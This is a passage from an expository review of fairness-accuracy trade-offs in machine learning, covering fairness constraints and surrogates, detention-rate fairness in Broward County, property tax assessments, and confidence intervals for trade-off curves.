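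Zhang and colleagues also offer a test of whether a lender needs a constraint, which calculates the largest decision gap that any classifier could produce from the available features. In their example, 51 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women have high grades, so no admission rule based only on grades can favour either sex by more than three percentage points.

### Searching for the right weight

Lohaus and colleagues' remedy, SearchFair, uses a convex relaxation to steer the model but checks the result against the real decision gap. It minimises

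loss + λR + β × (a squared measure of the model's complexity),

where R is a convex estimate of the decision gap with its sign left in, such as the upper estimate above. Suppose the model favours men by 20 points when λ is 0. As λ grows, that advantage shrinks, disappears and eventually becomes an advantage for women. SearchFair tries a λ halfway along the range, measures the decision gap, and keeps the half of the range in which the gap changes sign. Ten rounds narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width.

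SearchFair relies on a theorem that the decision gap changes continuously with λ. The complexity term makes the objective strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as sharply as some fixed parabola. It therefore has a single minimum, which moves gradually as λ changes. If almost nobody's score is exactly at the cutoff, a gradual change in scores also moves people across it gradually. So if the gap is positive at one λ and negative at another, it must be zero somewhere in between. The theorem applies to a whole population. In a finite sample, the gap jumps each time a person crosses the cutoff, so SearchFair may only get close to zero.

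By the same reasoning, a lender could use the search to find a model with any decision gap between the two extremes, and so plot loss against the decision gap. These models might not be the most accurate at each gap, because λ trades loss against R rather than against the gap.

Lohaus and colleagues compared SearchFair with the two linear constraints on six datasets, setting the linear constraints to require a mean-score gap of zero. SearchFair's decision gap was always very close to zero, and only a non-convex method by Cotter and co-authors matched it. On Adult and a Dutch dataset, the linear constraints gave reasonable results with linear models but left much larger gaps with flexible ones. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, they made little or no difference with either kind of model.

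The continuity theorem does not guarantee accuracy. On Adult, every method that achieved statistical parity predicted nearly the same outcome for everyone. Dai and colleagues estimate that closing the gap on Adult lowers accuracy by only about two points, which suggests that parity does not require such uniform predictions. However, their calculation allowed any set of decisions, including ones that depend on group membership, which SearchFair's models could not use.

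### Giving up convexity

Another option is a function shaped more like the step. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so one extreme score can't dominate the average. For the four people above, the estimated gap is −0.12 with the original scores and +0.12 after the subtraction. The signs are right but the gaps are too small. Multiplying every score by 10 first makes the function steeper, and the estimates become almost exactly −0.5 and +0.5.

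Yao and colleagues found that an adjustable sigmoid of this kind produced smaller decision gaps than the linear replacement on the Adult, COMPAS and Bank datasets. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (Padh, Antognini and colleagues, 2020) similarly uses the hyperbolic tangent, another S-shaped curve.

Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, impose a limit directly instead of adding a penalty. They require the lower group's rate of positive predictions to be at least a chosen share of the higher group's. With an ordinary sigmoid, the actual share fell well short of the chosen one, but multiplying the scores by 50 made the two nearly match. At a required share of 80%, their neural network met the limit on the Adult training data with 81.4% accuracy,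 about five percentage points better than predicting a low income for everyone.

A steep function also comes with a guarantee. If φ places every person within γ of 0 or 1, on the side that matches their decision, each group's average is within γ of its approval rate. The decision gap can then exceed the estimate by at most 2γ. (Khatti and colleagues give the allowance as γ, which is too small. If everyone in group A is at 0.9 and everyone in group B at 0.1, the estimate is 0.8 but the decision gap is 1.)

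The drawback is that a search may now stop at a local optimum. The model's owner can be confident that the model's decisions are as equal as the limit requires, at least on the training data, but not that it is the most accurate model available.

### Does the criticism apply to Berk et al.?

Lohaus and colleagues did not test Berk and colleagues' penalties, so applying their finding to those penalties is an inference. With a constant weight d, the group penalty is proportional to the square of Zafar and colleagues' covariance, because both depend only on the mean-score gap. As with the covariance, a lender can therefore reduce the penalty to zero and still have a large decision gap in either direction.

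The weights that Berk and colleagues used do not solve this. If all four people in the example repaid their loans, the group and hybrid penalties are both zero, although approval rates among repayers differ by 50 percentage points. The individual penalty is 4, but it can be tiny even when decisions are completely unequal. If everyone in group A scores 0.01 and everyone in group B scores −0.01, the lender approves all of A and none of B, yet the individual penalty is only 0.0004.

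This matters for the four datasets in the 2017 study with yes-or-no outcomes. If a bank applied a cutoff to the scores from the Default data, the Price of Fairness for halving the penalty would not show how much accuracy the bank had to give up to halve its decision gap. To find out, the bank would have to apply its cutoff to each model on the trade-off curve and measure accuracy and the decision gap again. The objection about flexible models is weaker here because Berk and colleagues used linear models with at most 36 features on these datasets.

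The criticism does not apply to the other two datasets, on prison sentences and crime rates, when the prediction itself is what affects people.

### Equal averages, unequal distributions

The group penalty can be zero even when predictions are much more spread out in one group than in the other. Suppose a model predicts sentences of two and ten years for two men, and six years for each of two women. Both groups average six years, so with a constant d the group penalty is zero. If a prison service later assigns everyone with a predicted sentence above eight years to a high-security prison, it will send half the men there and none of the women.

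*Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019) constrains the whole distribution of predictions. At every cutoff, the share of each group with predictions at or above it must be within ε of the share in the whole population. If ε is zero, both groups have the same share at any cutoff chosen later. If ε is 0.05, two groups' shares can differ by at most 10 percentage points at any cutoff.

Because there are infinitely many cutoffs, Agarwal and colleagues round the predictions, which run from 0 to 1, to a grid of 40 values in their experiments. For each grid value, they ask whether a person's prediction is at least that high, and they rewrite the regression loss as the sum of the losses from these yes-or-no answers. This turns regression into classification, with a fairness limit for each group at each grid value. Rounding adds at most 1/40 to the loss, which they scale to lie between 0 and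 1. Their algorithm alternates between increasing the weight on the limits that the current solution violates and refitting an ordinary model with the new weights.

These limits depend on how many people fall on either side of a cutoff, so they are not convex in the model's coefficients. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing at random among several models. Each group's expected rate is then a weighted average of the models' rates, which is linear in the probabilities of choosing them. In the four-person example, a lender that tossed a coin to choose between the original scores and the lowered ones would approve an expected 50% of each group, but two identical applicants could get different answers. The theory also assumes that each refitting step finds the best model, which Agarwal and colleagues had to approximate in practice.

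Agarwal and colleagues tested the method by the largest gap between groups at any cutoff. On law school grades and community crime rates, it did better than a linear model whose predictions were uncorrelated with race, which for two groups means that their average predictions were equal. On the Adult dataset, a method that enforced parity at only one cutoff had a slightly lower loss for the same largest gap. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the approximations in their refitting step.

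### Closing one gap can reverse another

A constraint that narrows the gap in decisions may widen a different gap. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) trained logistic regressions and small neural networks on Adult while capping the squared difference between men's and women's average predicted probabilities. The five caps ranged from 0.025, which allows a difference of 15.8 percentage points, down to 0.005, which allows 7.1. They also used adversarial training, in which a model learns from records altered slightly to cause errors. The results below are averages over three runs, tested on records with the strongest alterations.

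| Model and cap | Decision gap | Equal-opportunity gap | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, 0.025 | 15.4 points | +9.8 points | 70.7% |
| Logistic, 0.005 | 0.3 points | −19.9 points | 59.0% |
| Neural network, 0.025 | 14.8 points | +1.8 points | 73.1% |
| Neural network, 0.005 | 2.9 points | −22.5 points | 67.0% |

Both gaps are men's rate minus women's, and balanced accuracy averages the accuracy among high earners and the accuracy among everyone else. The models correctly identified high-earning men more often than high-earning women under the loosest cap, but under the tightest cap they identified high-earning women more often, by 19.9 points with logistic regression and 22.5 with the neural network. The equal-opportunity gap had reversed and become larger than it was under the loosest cap.

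Rivas and Frank's formula for the decision gap helps explain why. In Adult, about 31% of men and 11% of women are high earners, so

decision gap = 0.31 × (gap among high earners) + 0.69 × (gap among everyone else) + 0.20 × (women's rate among high earners − women's rate among everyone else).

Any useful model gives high earners the favourable prediction more often, so the last term is positive. If it is 0.10 and the decision gap is zero, the first two terms must add up to −0.10. Women must then get the favourable prediction more often than men among high earners, among everyone else, or both, and statistical parity doesn't determine which.

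The gap narrowed mostly because men received fewer favourable predictions. With logistic regression, a cap of 0.015 and unaltered records, men's rate of favourable predictions was 8.4 points lower than without the cap, while women's was only about one point higher. Among high earners, men's rate was 15.8 points lower and women's was 4.5 points higher.

The cap at which the equal-opportunity gap changes direction is uncertain. With logistic regression, the gap averaged +3.0 points at a cap of 0.020 and −2.7 points at 0.015, but the standard deviation between runs was about five points. The gap crossed zero in 18 of the 24 individual sequences of models. Rivas and Frank used a single dataset and did not apply the same caps without adversarial training, which may have shifted the crossing point. However, the formula holds for any dataset. A lender that tightens a limit on the decision gap should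 check the gap among people who would repay at every step, because giving up more accuracy may eventually widen that gap.

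## How large is the cost in practice, and is there always one?

Estimates of the cost of fairness vary widely. In Broward County, Florida, detaining black and white defendants at equal rates would have raised violent crime by an estimated 9%. In simulated property tax assessments, better data made the tax both more accurate and fairer in nearly every county where it clearly changed both. These results are compatible because the cost depends on how much the groups differ, which definition of fairness applies and how good the original model was.

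### What the cost depends on

Equalising approval rates makes even a perfect model less accurate if the groups repay at different rates, and the loss grows with the difference. Suppose a lender knows exactly who will repay, and that 70% of group A and 50% of group B will. It approves only those people, so its decision gap is 20 points. To equalise approval rates, it must refuse repayers in A or approve defaulters in B, and each point of the gap it closes requires wrong decisions for 1% of one group. If the groups are the same size, closing the whole gap lowers accuracy by 10 points. Accuracy would not fall at all if the groups repaid at the same rate. If everyone in A repaid and nobody in B did, it would fall by 50 points, to the accuracy of random guessing.

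Real lenders can't know who will repay, only how likely each person is to do so. In *The cost of fairness in classification*, Menon and Williamson (2017) use the same features to calculate two probabilities for each person: η, the probability of a positive outcome, and η̄, the probability of belonging to a particular group. The cost of fairness depends on how closely the two align. If the features that predict repayment also predict membership of group A, the lender can't use them without favouring A. A fairness constraint has little effect when those features are poor predictors of group membership.

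For the decision gap, the best rule approves a person when

η > c + λ(η̄ − π),

where c is the ordinary cutoff, λ is the fairness weight and π is the group's share of the population. Take a cutoff of 0.5, a weight of 0.2 and two groups of equal size. An applicant whose file suggests a 90% chance of belonging to the favoured group needs a 58% chance of repaying, while an applicant with a 10% chance of belonging to it needs only 42%. If the model knows each person's group, the rule reduces to one threshold per group, here 60% and 40%.

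Each decision that the extra term reverses adds |η − c| to the loss, the distance between that person's probability and the ordinary cutoff. The decisions closest to the cutoff change first, as in Dai and colleagues' method, so the early reversals add little. In a perfect model, every probability is 0 or 1, so nobody is near the cutoff. Its loss rises in a straight line, and closing the first point of the gap adds as much loss as closing the last. Menon and Williamson's worked examples include both shapes, a straight line when outcomes are certain and a curve when the probability changes gradually with a feature.

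A fairness rule can also leave accuracy unchanged, because the unconstrained model may already meet it. For example, if that model has a decision gap of 8 points, a rule that allows a gap of 10 changes nothing.

### Two limits on accuracy

For regression, Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, proves a lower bound on the error of any model that satisfies statistical parity, which here means that predictions have the same distribution in both groups:

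mean absolute error in group 1 + mean absolute error in group 2 ≥ difference between the groups' average outcomes.

The bound holds because, within each group, the average prediction differs from the average outcome by at most the mean absolute error. Under parity, both groups have the same average prediction, so their mean absolute errors must add up to at least the difference between their average outcomes.

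Suppose judges' sentences average six years for men and four for women. The errors for men and women must then add up to at least two years. A model could be wrong by a year for each sex, or predict men's sentences perfectly and be wrong by two years for women. If women are 6% of the cases, as in Berk and colleagues' sentencing data, the second model's overall error is only 0.12 years, or about six weeks. Zhao warns that a minority can lose accuracy this way even when overall accuracy hardly seems to change.

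The bound holds even when a perfect predictor exists, but it sets a minimum for the total error, not for the increase over the unconstrained model. If that model is already wrong by 1.5 years for each sex, its errors add up to three years and the bound doesn't require any more error.

Equalised odds limits accuracy differently. Because every group must have the same share of correct decisions among repayers, and likewise among defaulters, every group also has the same balanced accuracy, the average of those two shares. This means that

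balanced accuracy under equalised odds ≤ the best balanced accuracy attainable in the group that is hardest to predict.

If the available features allow 85% accuracy in group A and 70% in group B, no model under equalised odds can exceed 70% accuracy, even if A makes up 95% of the applicants. This is why equalised odds was so expensive in Hardt and colleagues' credit-score example. The lender can raise that 70% ceiling only by learning more about group B.

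### A threshold for each group

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) ask which rule a court should use to prevent as much violent crime as possible while meeting a fairness criterion. Detaining a defendant has an expected value of p − c, where p is the probability that the defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and c is the cost of one detention, measured in violent crimes prevented. With no fairness criterion, the court should detain everyone with p above c, regardless of race.

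Statistical parity requires detaining the same share of each group, and under that constraint, detaining the riskiest people in each group prevents the most crime. The risk threshold for detention then differs between the two groups unless that share of each happens to lie above the same risk level.

Thresholds are also best if the court must equalise false positive rates, meaning the detention rates among people who would not commit a violent crime. Suppose a rule detains 100 people with a 10% risk while releasing 150 people from the same group with a 40% risk. About 90 people in each set would not commit a violent crime, so the court can swap the two sets without changing the false positive rate. Detaining the higher-risk set prevents about 60 crimes instead of 10. The court can improve any rule with such swaps until it detains everyone above a threshold and nobody below it.

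With different thresholds, the court treats some defendants with the same risk differently because of their race. If it detains black defendants at a risk of 20% or more and white defendants at 10% or more, it will detain a white defendant with a 15% risk and release a black defendant with the same risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that a single threshold holds everyone to the same standard, which is one important idea of equality.

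In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) extend the result to partial fairness and to measures based on how much a decision helps or harms people. They prove that every rule on the trade-off curve still uses one threshold per group, but the rule sometimes selects people below the threshold instead of above it.

One of their examples resembles a medical treatment. A sick patient gains 1 from the treatment and a healthy one loses 1 through side effects. The hospital gains 1 by treating a sick patient and loses 0.5 by treating a healthy one. Fairness requires the average benefit to be similar in both groups.

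Suppose the hospital has to reduce the benefit to the better-off group. It can treat a healthy person in that group or refuse to treat a sick one. Either reduces the group's total benefit by 1, but the hospital loses 0.5 by treating the healthy person and 1 by refusing the sick one. It therefore starts by treating more people who are probably healthy, until it treats the whole group. If the gap is still too wide, it begins withholding treatment from the people most likely to be sick. In the example, this starts once the permitted gap falls below 0.18.

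No hospital should follow such a rule, which is a reason to distrust the fairness measure that led to it. The problem cannot arise under statistical parity, because it counts every positive decision equally, whoever receives it. The theorem covers only one fairness score at a time, so it does not apply to equalised odds.

A model may approximate separate thresholds without using group membership as an input. Wilms and Heitz examined an existing method that had no access to the sensitive attribute in the Adult data. In a model with a decision gap of 5 points, approval rates rose at different probabilities in the two groups, much as they would with separate thresholds. The method had presumably inferred group membership from other features.

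### Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the cost of three fairness rules from the records of 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County. Each defendant had received a COMPAS score within 30 days of arrest. Each had then either been arrested for a violent crime within two years or spent at least two years out of custody without such an arrest.

They fitted their own risk model, a logistic regression that did not use race, because it ranked defendants slightly better than COMPAS did. Adding race did not improve it. Each rule had to detain 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS classifies as medium or high risk. They split the data at random 100 times, each time fitting the model and choosing the thresholds on 70% of the records, then measuring the results on the other 30%. The table gives the averages, with violent crime shown relative to its level under a single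 threshold for everyone.

| Fairness rule | Estimated rise in violent crime | Detainees whom a single threshold would release |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Conditional statistical parity | 4% | 10% |

Conditional statistical parity requires equal detention rates among people who are alike on factors considered legitimate. The only such factor here was the number of prior convictions, grouped into four ranges. The 4% figure depends heavily on that choice. If every feature counted as legitimate, the rule would have no effect and the figure would be zero.

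The single threshold detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not later commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white ones. To detain 30% of each group, the court would have to detain a quarter fewer black defendants and two thirds more white ones.

These gaps arose because more black defendants had high estimated risks. One reason is that they were more likely to have prior arrests. Corbett-Davies and colleagues use simulated data to show that such gaps can remain even when groups have equal average risks. Suppose everyone in one group has a 20% risk, while half the other group has a 5% risk and half has a 35% risk. Both groups average 20%, but a threshold of 30% detains nobody in the first group and half of the second.

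The 9% estimate is for full parity. If the cost grows roughly with the square of the gap closed, as in the earlier examples, halving the gap in detention rates would raise violent crime by only a little over 2%. The estimate also assumes that the county keeps detaining 30% of defendants and changes nothing else, but Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that a county could offer social services to people it releases or replace detention with supervision.

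The outcome measured is also arrest rather than crime, and evidence from Cofone and Khern-am-nuai conflicts with evidence from Fogliato and colleagues, so it is unclear whether the true cost is lower or higher.

Berk and colleagues found only a mild rise in the Price of Fairness on almost the same records. They measured the squared error of scores, while Corbett-Davies and colleagues counted crimes under a fixed number of detentions, so the results do not conflict.

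### Three models, one dataset

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) reported eight evaluations of a tool that sets a separate threshold for each group after training. They covered criminal justice, income, law school, consumer credit, agricultural loans, healthcare, education and a benchmark collection. The law school and benchmark evaluations used the same 18,692 records, so the eight use seven data sources.

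In the benchmark evaluation, the models used law school records to predict who would pass the bar exam. The tool nearly closed the decision gap between racial groups for all three types of model, but the loss of accuracy varied widely.

| Model | Decision gap before | Decision gap after | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 32.9 points | 1.0 point | 14.8 points |
| Random forest | 33.6 points | 1.2 points | 1.0 point |
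| Gradient boosting | 34.2 points | 1.4 points | 15.9 points |

(A random forest averages many decision trees. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it.)

Narla cautions that the comparison changed two things at once, so it doesn't establish that choosing the right model makes fairness possible with almost no loss of accuracy. The original models used the software's default threshold, while the adjusted models used thresholds chosen to maximise balanced accuracy subject to the fairness rule.

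This matters most when one outcome is much more common than the other. Suppose 90% of candidates pass the exam, and a model that predicts a pass for nearly everyone is 91% accurate. Balanced accuracy gives the 10% who fail as much weight as the 90% who pass. A model tuned for balanced accuracy might correctly identify 80% of those who fail and 75% of those who pass. Its ordinary accuracy would then be 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 80% = 75.5%, which is 15.5 points lower than the first model's, even without a fairness constraint.

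Separating the two effects would have required an unconstrained model tuned for balanced accuracy, which Narla's study did not include. The reported losses are therefore closer to upper limits on the loss due to fairness than to estimates of it.

The random forest may have lost so little because Narla chose the thresholds on the training records, which random forests can fit almost perfectly. Their training accuracy was 100% on the education data and 99.6% on the healthcare data. A model that makes almost no mistakes on the training records already has nearly the highest possible balanced accuracy there, so changing the objective would hardly move its thresholds. This is an inference, since the study did not test it on the law school data.

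Accuracy fell less elsewhere, by 7.1 to 13.3 points on the healthcare data and by at most 3.5 points on the census and COMPAS data, where one model became slightly more accurate. Three of the eight evaluations did not measure the loss of accuracy.

Some models lost accuracy without becoming fairer. One model for the education data lost 7.6 points of accuracy while its decision gap grew from 23.5 points to 36.3. With thresholds chosen on records held back from training, the gap fell to 0.7 points. Among models with an initial gap below 5 points, the tool widened the gap in three cases out of four. On agricultural loans, for example, the gap for gradient boosting grew from 0.9 points to 3.1.

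Closing a gap can also change how a model treats everyone. Before the adjustment, gradient boosting on consumer loans predicted default for less than 4% of borrowers in each income group. Afterwards, it predicted default for about 40% in each, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted. The ratio between the poorest and richest groups' rates moved close to 1, but low-income borrowers were much more likely than before to be predicted to default. The change of objective probably explains much of this increase too.

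### Property taxes, where both improved

American counties tax homes in proportion to their assessed value. If a county assesses a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $500,000 home at $450,000, a 1% tax takes 1.2% of the cheaper home's value and 0.9% of the other's. Economists call such a tax regressive. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, found that 98% of counties had regressive assessments between 2018 and 2023, and that counties with more accurate assessments tended to have fairer ones.

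They used data on 26 million home sales in 2,844 counties and treated each sale price as the home's true value. They ran two experiments, fitting models for each county on earlier sales and testing them on the most recent year. In the first, they compared a linear model that used three features of a home, such as its size and age, with one that used as many as the county's data allowed. In the second, they started from the county's existing assessments and added census data on each neighbourhood, such as income and education. Here they excluded 17 states that cap increases in assessments.

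| Information added | Counties tested | Significant change in both accuracy and fairness | Both improved | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More features of the home | 2,059 | 908 | 907 | 1 |
| Census data | 1,619 | 238 | 229 | 9 |

The near-perfect record applies only to counties with clear changes. Census data did not clearly change both measures in about 85% of the counties tested.

A relation that Smith and colleagues derive helps explain why the two goals went together. Suppose we plot the ratio of assessed value to sale price against the sale price, with both on logarithmic scales. A slope of zero means that the tax is proportional, and a negative slope means that it is regressive. For two models with the same average error,

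rise in slope = (rise in variance of assessments + fall in mean squared error) / (2 × variance of sale prices),

where every quantity uses logarithms. When accuracy improves, a regressive tax therefore moves towards proportionality unless the assessments also become less spread out by more than the error falls. Assessors with little information tend to assess homes too close to the local average, which overvalues cheap homes and undervalues expensive ones. Better information usually spreads the assessments out, so both terms help.

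Accuracy can still improve while fairness gets worse. Between 2021 and 2023, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes in Cook County, Illinois, appealed their assessments at four times the rate of owners of the cheapest fifth. A successful appeal usually corrects an assessment that was too high. Appeals can therefore make assessments more accurate overall but shift more of the tax onto owners of cheaper homes.

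The choice of fairness measure also matters. In the property tax results, fairness means assessing homes in proportion to their value, so a perfectly accurate assessment is also perfectly fair. But a perfectly accurate model violates statistical parity whenever the groups' outcome rates differ. The property tax results are therefore weak evidence about how much accuracy a lender would lose by equalizing approval rates.

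The baselines were also weak. In a 2019 survey, only 16% of assessors' offices used regression-based valuation models. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that trade-offs may be more common where assessors already use the best available models. Their experiments added information and did not impose a fairness constraint, so they measured how much the counties could improve, not how much accuracy a constraint would sacrifice.

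### Does the trade-off exist at all?

Some researchers argue that the apparent cost of fairness comes from flaws in the data. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, assume that the recorded outcomes are correct but that the features are less informative about one group, so the best model makes more mistakes about that group. They study equal opportunity and illustrate the argument with exam scores.

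| Group | Average score, unqualified | Average score, qualified | Most accurate cutoff | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged | 0 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.3% |
| Disadvantaged | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 6.7% |

Half of each group is qualified. At the most accurate cutoffs, 2.3% of qualified people in the advantaged group fail, compared with 6.7% in the disadvantaged group. Lowering the disadvantaged group's cutoff to 2 equalises these rates, but 15.9% of its unqualified members then pass. The group's overall error rate rises from 6.7% to 9.1%, and this increase looks like the price of fairness.

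Now suppose the exam is distorted, and that unqualified people in the disadvantaged group would also average 0 without the distortion. A cutoff of 2 would then be the most accurate for both groups, with an error rate of 2.3%. The same cutoff reduces accuracy on the recorded scores but maximizes it on the undistorted ones.

Dutta and colleagues prove that such ideal data always exist in their setting, which uses an approximation to the error rates. They conclude that we should measure accuracy on ideal data rather than biased data.

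The proof does not show that the real world resembles the ideal data. Dutta and colleagues construct the ideal data so that the fair rule is also the most accurate one. They acknowledge that many datasets could meet their conditions, and suggest choosing the one closest to the recorded data. In the exam example, unqualified people in the disadvantaged group score lower in the ideal data than they actually did. A school would need separate evidence that the recorded scores were distorted in this way before it could dismiss the extra errors.

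Biased outcomes can create a false trade-off more directly. Suppose 70% of each group repays, but the lender wrongly records a tenth of group B's repayers as defaulters. A model that reproduces the records perfectly has a decision gap of 7 points. A model that predicts actual repayment perfectly has no gap, but it disagrees with the records for 7% of group B. If the groups are equal in size, switching to the fair model appears to lower accuracy by 3.5 points when it actually raises it by 3.5 points. The lender needs to know how many records are wrong, and for whom, to tell whether accuracy rose or fell.

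Collecting more information is easier to justify, because its benefits appear in the recorded data. Dutta and colleagues prove that a new feature makes qualified and unqualified members of a group easier to tell apart exactly when it contains information about the outcome that the existing features lack. In their example, the disadvantaged group takes a second test, on which unqualified people average 1 and qualified people average 2. The group's lowest possible error rate falls from 6.7% to 5.7%, and its error rate under equal opportunity falls from 9.1% to 7.3%. Fairness therefore adds 1.6 percentage points of error instead of 2.4.

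The case for a trade-off is that, for fixed data, a fixed loss and a fixed set of possible models, a fairness constraint can only remove models from the set. The best remaining model therefore cannot have a lower loss than the best unconstrained model. Menon and Williamson use this argument to show that demanding more fairness can never improve the best attainable performance. For the same reason, the Price of Fairness on the training data is never below 1. If only one model has the lowest loss and the constraint excludes it, the loss must rise.

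An experiment can show that this argument's assumptions do not hold in a particular case, but it cannot refute the argument itself. Each objection drops a different assumption.

| Objection | Assumption it drops |
|---|---|
| The recorded features or outcomes are biased | The recorded data are the right standard for accuracy |
| The owner could collect better information | The data are fixed |
| The existing model is poor | The baseline has the lowest possible loss |
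| The constraint reduces overfitting | The owner measures loss on the data used for training |

People who insist on a trade-off between fairness and accuracy keep all four assumptions, so they leave out improvements that an owner could make. Those who deny the trade-off often compare a fair model with an unfair one built with less information. If the owner used the better information without the fairness constraint, accuracy might rise further.

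The assumptions held fairly well in Broward County, where Corbett-Davies and colleagues compared rules that used the same risk estimates and detained the same number of people, but they held poorly in property taxation, where many counties could make better predictions with data the Census Bureau already publishes. Such a county should improve its model before it estimates how much accuracy a fairness constraint would take away. Otherwise, it may give up accuracy to fix a problem that better data would have reduced without that loss.

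## How reliable is a trade-off curve estimated from limited data?

Suppose a lender's trade-off curve shows that giving up one point of accuracy narrows its decision gap by eight points. That figure describes the past applicants in the lender's records, and a different sample would have produced a different curve. For future applicants, the eight points are only an estimate. When one group is small, the error in that estimate can be larger than the gain.

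### Two hundred people in the smaller group

Suppose the lender tests a model on 200 applicants from one group and 2,000 from the other, and the model approves about half of each. The standard error of an approval rate, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a rate p among n people. For the decision gap, the two groups' errors combine:

√(0.25/200 + 0.25/2,000) = 0.037.

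A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which here is about 7 percentage points. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in about 95% of samples. If the lender measures a gap of 12 points, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 19 points. If a fairer model has a measured gap of 9 points, the 3-point improvement may be noise.

Accuracy is easier to measure than the gap because the estimate is based on all 2,200 people. At 80% accuracy, its interval is only ±1.7 points. The interval on the gap depends mostly on the size of the smaller group, so collecting more records from the larger one hardly narrows it.

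| First group | Second group | 95% interval on the decision gap |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2,000 | ±7.3 points |
| 200 | 20,000 | ±7.0 points |
| 400 | 2,000 | ±5.4 points |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | ±3.1 points |

Equal opportunity is even harder to measure, because it depends only on people who would repay. If half of each group would repay, that leaves 100 people in one group and 1,000 in the other, and the interval widens to about ±10 points.

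Sampling error also inflates squared penalties. On average, the square of the measured gap exceeds the square of the true gap by the squared standard error, about 0.0014 here. This adds little to the penalty for a 20-point gap (0.04) but nearly doubles the penalty for a 4-point gap (0.0016). A lender that had cut its true penalty to 4% of the original would typically measure about 7%.

Even a large dataset can give unreliable estimates for a small group, such as older women of one ethnicity. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) cites evidence that fairness estimates for minority subgroups can vary greatly even when the whole dataset is large. It also warns that, for extremely small samples, researchers shouldn't rely on the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) reports a test of whether a method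 could detect a gap of 0.15 deliberately planted in the data. The method detected the gap in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had 5 members and in about 95% when it had 120.

Failing to find a gap in a small group is therefore weak evidence of fairness. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating such a group as unresolved and reporting its size, its raw disparity, a confidence interval and the smallest gap the test could reliably detect. For the lender with groups of 200 and 2,000 applicants, that smallest gap is about 10 percentage points if the test must detect it in 80% of samples. If a group is too small for any test, the paper suggests looking at other evidence, such as the features the model uses and documented practice.

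### Testing two models on the same people

If the lender tested two models on separate samples of this size, the interval on the difference between their gaps would be about ±10 points. Testing both on the same people usually narrows the interval, because people who get the same decision from both models don't affect the difference.

Suppose the two models agree about everyone in the larger group, and the fairer one approves six more of the 200 people in the smaller group. If it turns six refusals into approvals and changes nothing else, the gain is 3 points, with a margin of ±2.4 points. If it turns ten refusals into approvals and four approvals into refusals, the gain is still 3 points, but the margin is ±3.6 points, so the interval includes zero. The lender should therefore record how many decisions changed in each direction as well as the net change.

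### Choosing the best-looking point

A lender usually picks the point on the curve that looks best, and that point is more likely than the others to owe its result partly to luck. Suppose 20 models all have a true gap of 10 points. If their sampling errors were independent, with a standard error of 3.7 points, the smallest measured gap would average about 3 points. Models on the same curve make many of the same decisions, so their errors tend to be correlated. With a correlation of 0.9, the smallest measured gap would average about 8 points, still 2 points below the true gap.

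Measuring the curve on the training data also makes the trade-off look better than it is, because models fit chance patterns in that data, as Berk and colleagues found with their separate models for each group. The lender can avoid both errors by measuring the chosen model once, on records it did not use to train the models or to choose among them.

### A confidence band around the curve

Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, tested one model on two samples of the COMPAS data and got two different trade-off curves, one of which looked less fair than the other at accuracies between 62% and 66%. They therefore developed a way to draw a band that is likely to contain the best achievable trade-off.

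The first step is to train a single neural network to cover the whole curve. The network takes the fairness weight λ as an extra input alongside a person's features. Training uses randomly drawn values of λ, so the network learns to minimise the loss plus λ times a smooth estimate of unfairness for many values of λ at once. The analyst can then set λ to any value without retraining. In the experiments, training this network took about 105 minutes, while the usual approach took about 100 minutes for each of 40 models.

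They then run the network on calibration data, which they have kept out of training, and calculate intervals for accuracy and unfairness at each λ. One of the formulas they use, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a 95% interval for accuracy of

measured accuracy ± √(ln(40)/(2n)).

With 2,200 people, that margin is ±2.9 points. It is wider than the ±1.7 points above because it holds for any population and any sample size.

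The top edge of the band uses the pessimistic end of both intervals. Suppose the analyst can be 95% confident that a model is at least 78% accurate and has a gap of at most 14 points. The smallest gap achievable with at least 78% accuracy is then also at most 14 points, because this model already meets both limits. This holds even if the network is badly trained.

The bottom edge is harder to estimate because the network might have a gap of 8 points where a better model would have 3. A lower limit on the network's gap is therefore not necessarily a lower limit on the achievable gap. To check for this, Taufiq and colleagues separately train two more models at random values of λ. If either has a better trade-off than the network, they lower the bottom edge by the network's largest shortfall. They prove that the shortfall becomes negligible with enough training data, but we can't tell from two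 extra models how large it is on a particular dataset.

| Where a model's result falls | What its owner can conclude |
|---|---|
| Above the band | A model that is fairer and at least as accurate probably exists |
| Inside the band | Sampling error could explain any apparent shortfall |
| Below the band | The result is probably too good to be true, unless the network behind the band was badly trained |

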